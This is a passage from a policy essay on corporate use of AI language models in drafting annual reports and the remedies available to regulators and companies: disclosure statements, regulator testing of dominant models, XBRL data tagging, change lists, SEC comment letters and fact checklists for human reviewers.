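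In *Your Precocious Intern*, investors wanted companies to state clearly how they use AI in reporting. None of the annual reports that the UK's 350 largest listed companies published from 2020 to 2024 did so. The study recommends that companies make a general statement for now, and later a specific one that also confirms AI did not write the forecasts and opinions. Falcon Windsor advises companies on their reports, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them not to leave the work to software.

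The obvious objection is that a duty to disclose AI use would produce boilerplate about AI use. Here is an invented example:

> "We use artificial intelligence tools to support the preparation of our reports, subject to appropriate human oversight."

Almost any company could print this, and a language model would readily produce it. Disclosure rules have led to unhelpful text before. Dyer and colleagues found generic text on mandatory subjects that had little relevance to the company. Atkins cites a rule on comparing executives' pay with company performance, which produced results so confusing that companies had to add text to explain them.

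Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that boilerplate decreased outside the United States when accounting standards became compulsory, so whether a rule reduces boilerplate probably depends on what it requires. A company could be asked to state which sections a model drafted, which internal records the model received, and how many factual statements people checked and corrected. A specific statement such as "We checked 212 statements and corrected nine" is hard to copy from a competitor, but the figures are easy to game, since a company that checks carelessly will find fewer errors and look better.

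A confidential form for the regulator would provide much of what Chiu wants without adding a paragraph to every annual report. It would still depend on companies knowing whether they had used AI. The FRC's interviewees said that reporting software they already owned had built-in AI functions, which sometimes ran automatically. A finance director might truthfully report that the company had bought no drafting tool, without knowing that a model had rewritten half the MD&A. Other companies could avoid reporting AI use by calling it "editing". Neither a public nor a confidential statement would show investors which facts are missing from a disclosure.

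### Testing the dominant models

Chiu also proposes that regulators commission audits or tests of the dominant models, perhaps with synthetic data, to look for invented facts and errors that could spread. If a popular tool tends to omit bad news, a company that sees only its own drafts can't easily detect the pattern, but a regulator could find it and warn everyone.

The tests could require only modest staff time. Suppose a regulator tests five products on 20 invented companies with 50 planted facts each. At five minutes per fact, one person could check all 5,000 in about 417 hours, or a little over ten working weeks. Inventing realistic records would take longer, and the regulator would have to repeat the tests as developers replaced their models.

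It would also have to test whole products, because the software and instructions around a model can cause omissions too, as in Gun's study of debt covenants. A certificate could make matters worse if companies treated it as a reason to skip their own checks.

Chiu recognizes that securities regulators have limited power over the quality of AI systems in general. She would prefer a market with many models, so that no single model's errors could spread so widely, but she doubts that regulators can easily create one, given how a few companies came to dominate internet search. She suggests that companies might commission their own smaller systems, which would also keep their secrets safer, but she doesn't expect most to do so.

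### Standard facts as data

Some facts could be disclosed as data instead of prose. US companies already label the figures in their financial statements using XBRL, a standard that lets software read them. Regulators could extend this labeling to facts that now appear in risk factors or not at all, such as when major contracts end and what share of revenue each provides. Companies would still use prose for whatever is specific to them.

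This would have helped with the ferry operator whose new report dropped the end date of its state contract. Readers can easily miss a date that a language model has left out of a sentence, but an empty box is easy to see, and software can quickly find every empty box in the market's reports. Errors that appear in several companies' reports would also be easier to find if companies entered dates for new laws in the same format.

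The burden would fall hardest on small companies, and the SEC may instead reduce their XBRL requirements. According to XBRL US (2026), which promotes the standard, the SEC asks in its May proposal whether companies with total assets of $35 million or less should be exempt from XBRL in some or all of their reports. Some companies would also object to telling competitors and landlords exactly when their contracts end.

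Each box on a form needs a definition, and important information can fall just outside it. If companies must list customers that provide at least 10% of revenue, one with five customers at 9.8% each can leave the box empty, although those customers provide nearly half its sales. Companies might also treat the form as the complete list of what investors need and write less about risks that fit in no box, such as the engineers' worry about one old ferry.

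### Marking what has changed

Regulators could require companies to mark new and changed passages in each 10-K. Companies already have to report material changes to their risk factors during the year, and Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* lists the same duty for Form 10-S, the SEC's proposed half-yearly report. In the annual report, however, readers have to find the changes themselves.

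Marking every altered word would be easy but would add little, because anyone with both reports can have software do it, and it would be useless if a model had reworded every paragraph. A short list of changes in substance would be more useful. It would cover which risks are new, which have become more serious, and which facts the company has removed and why. Baxter could have written, "We now expect that charges for the Colleague pump may be substantial." A company that left such a change off its list would find it harder to argue later that the news had been easy to see.

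The list would make meaningless rewriting less attractive, since it would no longer hide anything. But it could discourage honest updates. A lawyer who already hesitates to delete an outdated warning will hesitate more if the deletion appears on the first page with a reason next to it. Some companies would respond by changing nothing and reporting "no material changes", though investors could at least check that statement against events.

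### Comment letters on generic text

SEC staff can already write to a company and ask how a generic risk applies to it. Item 105 gives them better grounds for this than its reputation suggests. Companies can ignore the part that merely discourages generic risks, but the rule also requires them to explain how each risk affects them. A specific question such as "Which of your suppliers could you not replace within six months?" is also much harder to answer with boilerplate than a request for "more specific disclosure".

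The May proposal would strengthen these letters slightly. Large and medium-sized companies must already disclose the substance of material staff comments that remain unresolved if they received them at least 180 days before the end of their financial year. According to Gibson Dunn, the proposal would extend this duty to all companies. If a company's year ends on December 31, the duty would cover only comments received by July 4, so the company could omit a dispute over an August letter from that year's report.

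SEC comment letters take staff time, and each one at first improves only one company's text. They may influence other companies because the SEC publishes the correspondence after a review ends. But law firms can also see which answers satisfied the staff. A sentence that was specific to one company could become next year's template, and a language model could adapt it for many clients. To prevent this, staff would have to ask for facts and vary their questions.

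Language models could help staff choose which companies to write to. Companies are already preparing for this kind of reading. One of the FRC's interviewees was piloting AI to compare an annual report with the issues the FRC had highlighted, and another used Copilot to check drafts against several auditors' checklists. This may well improve the reports, but it will lead companies to emphasize whatever the checklists contain.

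### People who look for particular facts

Everyone recommends human review, but it can easily become a formality. Chiu warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, and adds that a reviewer may not be able to master all the information the company brought in AI to handle. But she also cites experiments in which people used AI critically and caught its errors, and argues that training can encourage this. The FRC's interviewees described current training as patchy. Chiu also recommends that companies test their systems regularly and give reviewers checklists of common errors.

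A checklist of errors helps a reviewer find false statements, but to find omissions the reviewer needs a list of facts written before the draft. If a company lists 50 facts and a reviewer spends ten minutes looking for each in the draft and checking it against the records, the review takes a little over eight hours. That is little work for a listed company, and this is the only remedy here that could restore a missing lease before investors see the report. A regulator could require the review but couldn't easily tell whether the list was adequate, and a company that wanted to hide the lease would leave it off the list.

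Lawyers may object to the list for a better reason, which is that it would record in writing what the company knew and chose not to publish, and investors could obtain it in a lawsuit. If an omitted fact later turned out to matter, the company could not claim that it hadn't known about it. Regulators could reduce this risk by treating a careful list, with a reason for each omission, as evidence that the company had not been reckless. Otherwise, companies may decide it is safer not to write the list.
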